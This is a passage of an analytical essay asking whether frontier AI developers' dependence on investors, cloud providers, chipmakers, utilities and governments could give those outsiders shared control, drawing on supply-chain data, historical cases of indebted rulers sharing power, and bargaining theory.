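# Can investors, chipmakers, cloud providers and governments use AI firms' dependence on them to win shared control?

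## What frontier AI firms need from outsiders, and the argument built on it

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the AI laboratories inside Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. Training and running these models requires compute, the computing capacity supplied chiefly by specialised chips in data centres. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware, and Anthropic owns little of what it uses.

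A counterparty is an outsider whose money, goods or permission a developer needs: an investor, a cloud provider, a chipmaker, an electricity utility or a government. Rulers short of money have at times had to share power with the people who could supply it, and some of AI firms' counterparties might extract something similar. Whether they can depends on their leverage, which in bargaining means the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. (In finance the same word means borrowing, a different matter.)

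### Tracing one model's inputs

Anthropic's model Claude makes a convenient example, because the company published a long prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Money is the first input that frontier AI firms need from outsiders. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers, beside venture firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed. OpenAI shares some of these backers. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February and named the company's needs as "compute, distribution, and capital". OpenAI was still raising money in November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Money is probably the quickest input to replace, at least for a firm that investors favour. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing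 by early June 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It therefore took the company about half a year to reach a new class of investor. A developer that had lost investors' confidence could not count on doing the same.

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, and most of it comes from cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines in them. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, joined by SpaceX from May 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held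 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

How long it takes to replace a cloud provider depends partly on what the developer will pay. Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and it concedes in its amended prospectus that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than multi-year capacity, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Large long-term blocks take longer to arrive. Some of the capacity Anthropic has already ordered starts only between 2028 and 2031, and the software that lets it shift work between different makers' chips took years to build. A supplier can leave much faster, since either side may end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027.

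Anthropic cannot easily leave most of its suppliers. Its cloud deals are largely compute commitments, contracts that oblige a developer to pay for future capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic owes much of the money however little compute its customers use.

The data centres contain accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary processors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes Nvidia as the leading designer, AMD as a competitor, and Broadcom as the partner of large data-centre operators, including Google, that want their own chips. A single firm supplies about 86 per cent of all accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, which are steps that few actors control and that others cannot quickly replace. Even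 so, Anthropic already spreads its work across Nvidia and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so a developer with years of preparation can move between designs.

An AI firm that switches chip designers usually still depends on the same foundry, the factory that makes the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips. It also does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one part. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, finds that no alternative currently matches TSMC's packaging in scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Economists often measure market concentration by adding the squares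 of each firm's percentage share, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* gives scores of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for packaging and about 10,000 for lithography.

The recent shortage gives a rough minimum for how long it would take to replace a supplier at this end of the chain. Epoch AI dates the start of tight supply in advanced wafers, packaging and memory to 2023. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) still reported shortages of advanced wafers and packaging in April 2026. If incumbents could not catch up in three years, even with customers competing for every wafer, a newcomer without a plant would presumably need longer. Buyers of lithography machines have no alternative supplier.

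A finished data centre still needs electricity, which usually means a connection from a local utility or grid operator. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that the immediate risk is a lack of power at the right place and time, more than a global shortage. Firms can sometimes contract for a large power plant sooner than anyone can build the high-voltage line to carry its output, because the line needs permits, land and a long construction period. Starting in 2022, some housing developers in West London learned that they might wait until 2037 for a connection, partly because data centres had taken up local capacity. That 15-year wait is extreme and concerns homes, and a data-centre builder can look for another district. Still, the wait for power is one reason to read announced deals with care. Morningstar's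 *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* separates the capacity a developer has under contract from the capacity that has power and permits and is running.

The last input is permission from governments, which issue building permits, license chip exports and can restrict the models themselves. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) wrote in June that the risk to prospective Anthropic shareholders is that the government can shut it down. A firm can't get a government's consent from another supplier. A developer can put its data centres elsewhere, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that the largest electricity customers keep this option. Otherwise, the developer has to comply, go to court, or wait for the law or the government to change, which may take years.

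### Financial, physical and legal dependence

The links in this chain create three kinds of dependence, which need not fade together.

Financial dependence is a firm's need for other people's money. It shrinks as the firm earns or stockpiles its own, and it has already shrunk at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

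Physical dependence is the need for data centres, chips and electricity. Money reduces this dependence only slowly. A rich developer can outbid a poorer one for existing chip-packaging capacity, but it cannot create another chipmaker like TSMC by next year.

Legal dependence is the need for permission, and neither profits nor a warehouse full of chips will remove it.

A developer can depend on one company in several of these ways at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also rent computers to it, compete with it and buy its models. Forlini quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A government's hold over AI firms comes mainly from law and from its purchases, and a government that buys a developer's models has something to lose by stopping their sale. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks organisations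 by how far up the chain they stand, and it places TSMC among the highest and the US military and federal agencies, as buyers, among the lowest. The ranking fits the rest of the evidence, though its exact order deserves little weight because it rests on public data from a search that began with model providers.

### Developers that own more of the chain

The five leading developers depend on outsiders to very different degrees. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

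| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

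Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly on chips it designed. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre 2024) describes Google's parent, Alphabet, as working at the frontier of chip design, cloud services and AI models, and Anthropic as working at the frontier of AI models only. SpaceX now rents machines to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic will lease chips in dedicated data centres, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, to rely less on competitors' clouds. Partners will still secure the land and power and manage the sites, so for now the programme changes whom Anthropic depends on more than it ends that dependence.

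A threat to withhold investment or cloud capacity could therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic badly, but it would matter much less to Google. Only the foundry, the memory makers, ASML, the electricity grid and the law could constrain all five developers. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had to accept outside control, they could object that this would give the lead to rivals that own their machines, and they might well be right.

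### Pacts and shared control

A pact is a deal in which power holders give up part of their control in return for guarantees or resources. Shared control means that others have a lasting, enforceable say in how a developer builds, releases or uses its AI. An outside body's right to veto a model's release would count if a court would uphold it and the developer could not cancel it at will. A discount, a supply contract or a regular briefing would not count.

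Owning shares in an AI firm does not guarantee control over it either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares with no votes except where the law requires them, and describes the holders as "primarily strategic business partners". The shares give these partners a financial stake in Anthropic's success but almost no formal say over its models.

### The argument in five premises

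The case for expecting shared control to come out of dependence runs as follows.

1. **Developers cannot continue at the frontier without inputs that outsiders hold.** Ownership records and delivery times would test this, as would the fate of any developer that lost a major supplier.
2. **Those outsiders can afford to withhold them.** The evidence to look for is how much of a supplier's income comes from one developer, and whether other buyers are waiting.
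3. **They would ask for shared control, and not only for money or privileges.** The terms that investors, suppliers and governments have actually sought bear on this directly.
4. **Developers would rather concede than switch supplier or wait.** Past disputes can show what they did under pressure.
5. **The concession outlasts the need.** Here the test is what became of earlier concessions once the party that made them had found other money or another supplier.

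AI developers clearly need outside inputs, but it is less clear how much any single outsider matters. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. There are therefore other machines to rent, though the same few companies own many of them and most contain chips from the same foundry. Outsiders also need the developers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX earned 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue in 2026 from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX could end that contract, but doing so would cost it heavily.

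The argument needs all five premises to reach its full conclusion, but outsiders still gain something if one fails. If they have the power to refuse but care only about price, developers will pay them more and go on deciding as before. If they win a veto that lapses once the developer has its own data centres, they will have had a say over AI for a few years, which could matter a good deal given how fast the technology is moving.

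## When shortage of money made rulers share power

The comparison between AI firms and rulers short of money relies heavily on three cases: England after 1688, South Africa after 1985 and Poland in the 1980s. In each, outsiders held back money and a government later gave up power. It is less clear how far the lack of money caused the government to give up power, and that power did not always go to the people who had held back the money.

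### England after 1688

The Stuart kings, who took the English throne in 1603, usually spent more than they received. The Crown's lands had once brought in about half its income, but the kings sold them to cover each year's shortfall, which made the next year's larger. Parliament could grant taxes, typically for wars, but in return it demanded limits on royal power that the kings would not accept.

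So the kings borrowed, often by force. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, at 10 per cent for one year. James paid the first year's interest, but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal every year after that. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. People who refused to contribute to the forced loan of 1626 risked prison or military service abroad. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

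A king could do this because nobody could make him pay. He appointed the judges and could dismiss them, as James dismissed Chief Justice Coke. He had some reason to repay if he wanted to borrow again, but a king fighting for survival cared little about his credit in ten years' time. Lenders understood this, so on the eve of the 1688 revolution the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at between 6 and 30 per cent, while the Dutch were borrowing £5 million long term at 4 per cent.

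For most of the seventeenth century, Parliament did not win a share of power by refusing to grant money. North and Weingast think the refusals made matters worse, because a poorer king searched harder for other income. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, but then he sold more and the price fell to £220. Charles I raised customs duties without Parliament's consent, and in the 1630s he could almost govern without calling it. Parliament fought a civil war to stop him, and his sons repeated much of the pattern after the monarchy returned in 1660.

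In 1688 James II lost the throne to William of Orange, and Parliament set terms. Only Parliament could raise new taxes. It gained a veto over government spending and the right to audit it. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and he lost some of his freedom to call and disband Parliament. In exchange Parliament voted enough taxes to pay for William's war against France. North and Weingast argue that the bargain held because Parliament's side had already removed two kings and could credibly threaten a third, and because William was getting the money he needed.

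Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. Annual spending rose from £1.8 million to £7.9 million. Parliament set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Loans to the Crown went through the Bank, and if the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments. A king who broke one promise would therefore have had trouble spending the next loan. The government paid 14 per cent on its first large long-term loan in 1693 and 3 per cent on a loan in 1731.

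Critics dispute how much of this the new constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688 and moved largely with wars. Gregory Clark examined private returns on land and rent charges in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) and found no break at the revolution. North and Weingast's own figures partly support the critics, since 14 per cent is well inside the range the Crown paid before 1688. The jump in the amount lent is harder to explain without the new constitution, though rising taxation since the 1640s must account for part of it.

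Shortage of money does not explain the revolution itself well. James II was not especially poor. North and Weingast trace his fall to his attempt to pack Parliament by rewriting borough charters, and then to his attacks on his own supporters. Many historians consider his Catholicism the main cause. William was the one who badly needed money, so dependence better explains why the settlement lasted than why it came about.

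Medieval kings had also mostly honoured their debts until a second, more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale. William had no second source, because Parliament had limited the Crown's independent income.

### South Africa, 1985 to 1994

By 1985 South Africa's government, banks and companies owed foreign lenders about $24 billion, more than half of it due within a year. Lenders normally roll over such debts by extending the old loan or replacing it with a new one. At the end of July, about ten days after President P. W. Botha declared a state of emergency in parts of the country, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped rolling over its loans. Other banks followed, and more did so after Botha rejected major reform in a speech on 15 August. The currency collapsed. The government closed the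 financial markets for several days and then froze repayment of about $14 billion of the debt.

The banks wanted their money back. Chase's chairman, Willard Butcher, later said that the bank had withdrawn to protect its assets and had never set out to change South Africa. Fritz Leutwiler, the Swiss banker who mediated, did press for some sign of reform. Church leaders including Desmond Tutu urged the banks to offer new terms only if the government stepped down. The banks instead made agreements in 1986, 1987 and October 1989 to be repaid in instalments, the last of which set a schedule that ran to the end of 1993.

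Haggard and Kaufman (1989), in *The Politics of Stabilization and Structural Adjustment*, found similar priorities in debt talks across the developing world. Negotiators assumed that debtors would pay in full, bear most of the burden of changing policy, and negotiate with their creditors individually. The policies in dispute were mainly economic, such as budgets and exchange rates. Debtors also had some leverage, since large ones got lower interest rates than small ones and could hint that they might not pay at all.

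Foreign governments asked South Africa for more than the banks did. In October 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment and most new loans, and its conditions for lifting sanctions included the release of Nelson Mandela, the legalisation of banned parties and talks with black leaders. Congress was close to demanding that the South African government share power, though it sought no share for the United States.

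Botha did not yield. He extended the state of emergency to the whole country in June 1986 and detained thousands of people. The financial pressure took effect slowly. South Africa was repaying old debt and could borrow little more, so it had to earn more abroad each year than it spent there, which held down growth.

F. W. de Klerk, who succeeded Botha in 1989, legalised the African National Congress (ANC) on 2 February 1990 and released Mandela nine days later. Formal constitutional talks opened in December 1991 and broke down in mid-1992, partly over the size of the majority needed to approve a new constitution. The ANC and its trade-union ally, COSATU, called a general strike that August. In September the government and the ANC signed an agreement that restarted the talks.

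The interim constitution of 1993 gave each side something it badly wanted. Every adult would have a vote. For up to five years, any party with enough seats could claim a place in the cabinet, and existing civil servants had assurances about their jobs and pensions. The ANC won nearly 63 per cent of the vote in April 1994. Mandela became president, de Klerk became one of two deputy presidents, and the banks got their repayment schedule.

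De Klerk had reasons to negotiate apart from money. The townships had been in revolt since 1984, and the unions had grown strong enough to stop large parts of industry. The end of the Cold War deprived the ANC of Soviet backing and made it look less dangerous to white voters, a point de Klerk stressed. Four and a half years passed between Chase's decision and the legalisation of the ANC, long enough that these other causes could have contributed. The shortage of money probably helped convince the government that it could not hold out indefinitely. But it had to negotiate with the ANC in particular because most of the country supported the ANC, which could help halt the economy.

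### Poland, 1980 to 1989

Poland's communist government borrowed heavily from Western banks and governments in the 1970s to buy machinery, which it expected to pay for with exports. Exports fell short, and by 1980 it owed more than $20 billion. That July it raised meat prices, setting off a wave of strikes. At the end of August it signed an agreement in Gdańsk that allowed independent trade unions, and one of them, Solidarity, soon had around 10 million members. The debt led to the demand for an independent union indirectly, because the government passed some of the cost of repaying its lenders on to workers.

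In March 1981 Poland told its bankers that it could not pay. General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law that December and locked up Solidarity's leaders. Thomas Theobald of Citibank said that his bank's only test was whether a country could pay its bills. Western banks signed an agreement to reschedule Poland's debt in April 1982, while martial law was still in force.

Western governments were tougher. They suspended their own debt talks and most new credit, and the United States blocked Poland's entry to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They asked Jaruzelski to end martial law, free the prisoners and resume talks with Solidarity and the Catholic Church. He lifted martial law in 1983 and freed nearly all the political prisoners in 1986, the year Poland joined the IMF, but Solidarity stayed illegal. Outside pressure probably helped get people out of prison, but over five years it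 did not win anyone a share in government.

Strikes in the spring and summer of 1988, after another round of price rises, changed that. By then the debt was approaching $40 billion. In late August the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, offered talks to Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa. The government hoped that Solidarity would share the blame for painful economic reforms, and Solidarity wanted to be legal again.

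The Round Table talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989, with the Church as a go-between. The two sides agreed to legalise Solidarity and to hold a partly free election. Candidates from outside the ruling bloc could compete for 35 per cent of the seats in the lower house and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The communists expected to remain in charge. In June Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 seats in the Senate. The communists' smaller allied parties then changed sides, and in August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister. In 1991, after power had changed hands, Western governments agreed to cancel half of what Poland owed them.

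Soviet policy is a serious alternative to debt as an explanation. Poland was also deep in debt in 1981, yet its government crushed Solidarity, with Soviet encouragement. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the Polish government. Events elsewhere in the bloc also suggest that debt was not the main cause. Czechoslovakia owed relatively little, yet its communists gave way within weeks that autumn. Nicolae Ceaușescu had paid off almost all of Romania's foreign debt by early 1989 so that no creditor could press him, which caused severe shortages. Romanians overthrew and shot him that December. Debt may still help explain why Poland's rulers were among the first to negotiate, because they could not fix the economy without some cooperation from the workers who kept striking.

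### What crisis does to the terms

Haggard and Kaufman's *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions* (1995) examines whether an economic crisis changes the terms on which a regime leaves power. It compares countries that moved to democracy during a crisis, including Argentina, Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines, with others whose economies were doing reasonably well, such as Chile, South Korea and Turkey. A Council on Foreign Relations article on China's slowdown summarizes the starting point, which is that downturns break the "authoritarian bargain" between citizens and rulers. Business owners then desert the regime, protest grows and the leaders quarrel. This leaves the ruler with less control over when to go and what to keep.

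Chile and Argentina make the sharpest contrast. Augusto Pinochet lost a plebiscite in 1988 while Chile's economy was growing. He left the presidency in 1990 with most of his constitution in force, a bloc of appointed senators, and command of the army until 1998. Argentina's generals left in 1983 in the middle of a debt crisis. The new government annulled the amnesty they had given themselves and put the former junta leaders on trial. But the generals had also just lost the Falklands War, which would have discredited them in any economy. Brazil fits the pattern less well, because its armed forces kept considerable influence after 1985 despite heavy debts and high inflation.

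If Haggard and Kaufman are right, outsiders would get better terms from an AI firm in financial trouble than from a flourishing one. But they compared only regimes that gave up power. A crisis could weaken a ruler's bargaining position in the final talks without making such talks more likely.

### Counting the cases

*Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within*, by Knutsen and Djuve, tests whether economic crises push rulers to liberalise. The working paper was written for V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, and covers more than 2,000 regimes in about 200 countries between 1789 and 2018. Regime changes that the people in power helped to steer were more likely during an economic crisis. But when Knutsen and Djuve separated the liberalising changes from the rest, they found a systematic link only for the rest, which include self-coups, where a sitting leader seizes extra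 powers.

*Regime Transitions Revisited*, a dissertation that draws on this research, gives an example of each. In Zambia, after years of economic crisis and growing opposition, President Kaunda allowed multiparty elections in 1991. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori won office during a slump and carried out a self-coup in 1992. The Peruvian pattern was much more common.

This is a serious problem for the analogy, but not a conclusive one. Liberalisation led by the people in power is rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Economic crisis is also a poor measure of leverage, because a government can lose its lenders without a slump, or suffer a slump when no lender has much leverage over it.

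*Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* (Krishnarajan, 2018) finds that long slumps and high inflation destabilised regimes most, while sovereign debt crises, in which a government cannot pay what it owes, did so less. This weakens the analogy, since a debt crisis is the closest of these to an AI firm unable to pay its bills. Krishnarajan also lists many autocrats who stayed in power through long recessions, including Mobutu in Congo from 1975 to 1983 and Paul Biya in Cameroon from 1987 to 1994, and finds that income from natural resources helped autocrats survive.

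*Contingent Democratization* (2015) suggests one reason why studies of crisis disagree. It compared countries and found that economic crises trigger democratic transitions only where the state's involvement in the economy exceeds a certain level. When rulers own or direct much of the economy, people hold them responsible for its failures, and business owners have more reason to join the protesters. Communist Poland fits this description well, since the state owned most of industry and set the price of meat.

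Nonviolent protest was linked to rulers opening up from within, while economic crisis was not. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) covers 173 countries between 1900 and 2019. In an ordinary year, the chance of a regime change led by those in power was below 2 per cent. In a year that followed mass mobilisation, it was between 3 and 5 per cent. Nonviolent movements came before both democratising and other changes, while violent movements tended to come only before the others. Movements may gather where a regime is already weakening, so protest may not explain all of the difference.

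Once talks begin, how the opposition is organised seems to matter a great deal. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* (Iakovlev, 2022) covers 45 attempts since 1974 to negotiate a way out of authoritarian rule. Of these, 29 led to democracy, seven produced a pact without democracy and nine collapsed. Iakovlev counted a country as fully democratising if its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by at least 0.15 within three years. The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that reliably go with an outcome.

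No talks collapsed when a trade union took part, and democracy followed in every such case except Sudan in 1985. Talks without unions also tended to succeed where a party or military regime faced either an established opposition party or the Catholic Church. Together, these two routes account for 69 per cent of the democratic outcomes.

Iakovlev argues that a strong organisation can make both its threats and its promises credible. A union can call a strike that hurts the economy, and because its members are used to following its leaders, it can also call the strike off. Poland in 1989 had every favourable condition in the study. South Africa is coded as a party regime facing an established opposition party, with no union in the negotiations, though this leaves out the street actions of COSATU, a union federation.

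The study does not include foreign debt among its conditions, and every case begins with rulers who have already agreed to talk. It therefore does not test whether shortage of money led them to negotiate. It is better evidence about why only some of them then gave up power.

### Rulers who ran short and stayed

The same pressure led to different outcomes in Benin and Togo, two neighbours in West Africa. By 1989 Benin's state banks had failed and the government could not pay its employees. Unions went on strike, and France, the main donor, made further aid conditional on reform. President Mathieu Kérékou called a national conference in February 1990, which declared itself sovereign and took most of his powers. He lost an election the following year and left office.

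Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, accepted a similar conference in 1991, and it stripped him of most of his powers too. That December, soldiers loyal to Eyadéma captured the new prime minister in an attack on his residence. Western donors later cut off much of their aid. In November 1992 the unions began a general strike that lasted about nine months, but Eyadéma stayed in power until he died in 2005.

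Iakovlev records the Togolese talks of 1991 as a failure with none of the favourable conditions present, whereas Benin's talks included a union, the Church and an established party. The long strike is still a problem for any theory that relies on organised labour, because Togo's unions did enormous economic damage and lost. Eyadéma's army, recruited largely from his own ethnic group, was willing to use force for him. North and Weingast similarly doubt that the English king's opponents would have succeeded in the 1640s if he had kept a standing army.

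Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe fell behind on its payments to the World Bank and the IMF around 2000 and lost most of its Western finance. The government paid its bills by printing money, until hyperinflation destroyed the currency in 2008. Mugabe came second in the first round of that year's presidential election, but his opponent, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew from the second because of violence against opposition supporters.

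Neighbouring governments brokered a power-sharing pact, and Tsvangirai became prime minister in February 2009. Mugabe kept the presidency and controlled the army and other security forces throughout the coalition. The economy recovered once Zimbabweans were using US dollars. The coalition ended when Mugabe won a disputed election in 2013.

Mugabe's creditors, like Chase Manhattan and Citibank before them, wanted to be repaid. Where lenders' refusal to lend did lead to shared power, as it may have in South Africa and Poland, an organised opposition inside the country asked for that power and could hurt the government if it refused. In England, by contrast, the same class of people supplied the money and asked for the power. Parliament represented the owners of wealth, who paid the taxes and stood to lose from forced loans, and it wanted a permanent say over the king who spent their money.

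Most of an AI firm's suppliers and investors look more like the banks than like Parliament. Even if a cloud provider stopped renting machines to OpenAI, somebody would still have to demand a say over its models and be able to hold out for one. A legislature could do that, and perhaps a firm's own engineers could too, since their work is hard to replace. Governments come closest to Parliament's position, because they can refuse permission and may also want a share of control.

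## When dependence becomes bargaining power

A developer can depend heavily on an outsider and still concede nothing, because a rival may sell the same thing or the outsider may lose as much as the developer if they stopped doing business. Sociologists and economists have studied this problem since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with ordinary firms in mind, and much of what they found applies to AI developers and their suppliers.

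### Power and the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide. It falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of switching. In one of Emerson's examples, a house builder who needs a loan depends less on any one lender if there are others in town.

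Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one side could overcome in the other. Power can therefore go unnoticed until someone makes an unwelcome demand. If a cloud provider has never asked a developer to delay a model, nobody knows how the developer would respond.

Dependence usually runs both ways, and Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. The weaker party can reduce this advantage by needing less of what the other side supplies, as a developer does when it learns to train models with less compute. It can also find another source or make itself more valuable to the stronger party. Or it can join forces with others who deal with the stronger party, as workers do in a union, so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to.

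Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built on this idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding work of resource dependence theory. They judged an organisation's dependence on an outsider by how important the resource it supplies is, who decides how that resource is used, and how many other sources exist.

A resource may account for a tiny share of an organisation's costs and still be critical, because the organisation could not function without it (Nienhüser 2008, *Resource Dependence Theory*). For example, a building permit costs almost nothing compared with a data centre, but the builder cannot lawfully start without the permit.

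A supplier's discretion over whom it serves is easier to overlook. A cloud provider that has signed a five-year contract has given up most of its freedom to decide who uses the machines it covers. It could break the contract, but it would owe damages and alarm its other customers. It regains its leverage when the contract comes up for renewal, or when the developer wants more computing power than it ordered. Many electricity utilities have even less discretion, because the law requires them to serve customers in their area.

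Pfeffer and Salancik also thought that an outsider must be able to see whether the organisation has complied. Nienhüser describes how organisations prevent this, for example by controlling information or giving the impression that they have already met the demand. A supplier can check a higher price on an invoice, but would find it much harder to check whether a developer had tested a model properly before release. Control may therefore be harder to enforce than price, even for a supplier with plenty of leverage.

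Giving in also tends to invite further demands, according to Nienhüser, because others see the first success and expect to succeed too. A developer might therefore refuse to grant even a modest veto that it could easily tolerate.

Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more guarded, because much of the early evidence compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries need not hold among firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that the sharing of directors between competitors varied with how concentrated an industry was. But American law had barred competitors from sharing directors since 1914, so the firms they counted as competitors were probably ones like DuPont and Avon, which official statistics grouped together under chemicals. Wry (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, addresses a broader complaint, dating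 back to Pfeffer, that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". The point about alternatives has stronger support, since economists reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

An outside option is what a party gets if a negotiation fails. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If they are dividing money, each gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, the extra value the deal creates.

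Suppose a developer and a cloud provider can together make $100 million a month. Without a deal, the developer would make $20 million with the machines it already has, and the provider would make $50 million from other customers. The surplus, in millions, is 100 − 20 − 50 = 30. If the developer's share is *x* million, its gain is *x* − 20 and the provider's gain is (100 − *x*) − 50. The product of these gains is largest when *x* is 35, so the developer gets $35 million and the provider gets $65 million. Each gets $15 million more than it would have made without a deal.

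If a second provider appears and the developer could make 45 by going there, the surplus from the original deal falls to 5. The developer now gets 47.5 and the first provider 52.5, so the first provider's gain over its outside option drops from 15 to 2.5. The developer needs as much compute as before, but the first provider can no longer do it much harm by refusing the deal.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that bargainers who take turns making offers reach nearly the split given by the Nash bargaining solution when they lose little from delay. Applying the result requires choosing the right disagreement payoffs, because what each side earns while talks continue can affect the split differently from what it would earn by walking out for good. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the prediction that an outside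 option affects the split only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it. The prediction performed well against the conventional method, which treats outside options as the disagreement payoffs.

In the example, suppose the developer earns 20 and the first provider earns 50 while they are still negotiating, and a second provider offers the developer an exclusive long-term contract worth 30. The conventional method would raise the developer's share from 35 to 40. If the experiment is a good guide, the share would stay at 35, because the developer would not leave a deal worth 35 for one worth 30. If the contract were worth 45, the first provider would have to match it and would keep 55. A developer should therefore gain little from a second provider that is clearly worse, though even a mediocre one would help if the developer could rent from it by the month during the dispute.

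A counterparty could take part of its share of the gains from a deal as control instead of cash. Suppose that a veto over model releases would make the developer worse off by 10 and is worth 4 to a cloud provider. Both do better if the provider takes cash instead. If the veto is worth 12 to the provider, both gain by including it and cutting the provider's cash by 11. Leverage affects how much a counterparty can get in total, but whether it gets shared control depends on whether it values that control more than the developer loses by granting it.

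A party's outside options depend on everyone else's. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (Rong and Tang, 2026) defines them as what a buyer and a seller would each get in the rest of the market if they could no longer trade with each other. The economist Manea gives the example of a buyer who can deal with any of four sellers but is still in a weak position, because each seller also has two other buyers who can't buy from anyone else, and so can do well without the first. A developer with accounts at four cloud providers is similarly weak if all four have customers waiting.

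Scarcity also lets a supplier make its customers bid against each other. *Network Exchange Theory* (Sheldon, 2015) describes a classroom exercise in which neighbours in a network bargain over how to split a dollar, and each person can make only one deal. A person between two others can shut one of them out. The person left out would rather take a few cents than nothing, so in theory the two bid against each other until the person in the middle gets nearly the whole dollar. A supplier with one block of chips to sell and two developers who need it is in the same position.

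### Refusing together

In a simple example, a developer has three suppliers of the same input, any two of which can meet its needs. The developer makes 100 with two or three of them but only 20 with one. If one supplier refuses to supply, the developer loses nothing, because the other two fill the gap. If two refuse together, the developer falls to 20, which gives the pair as much leverage as a single irreplaceable supplier.

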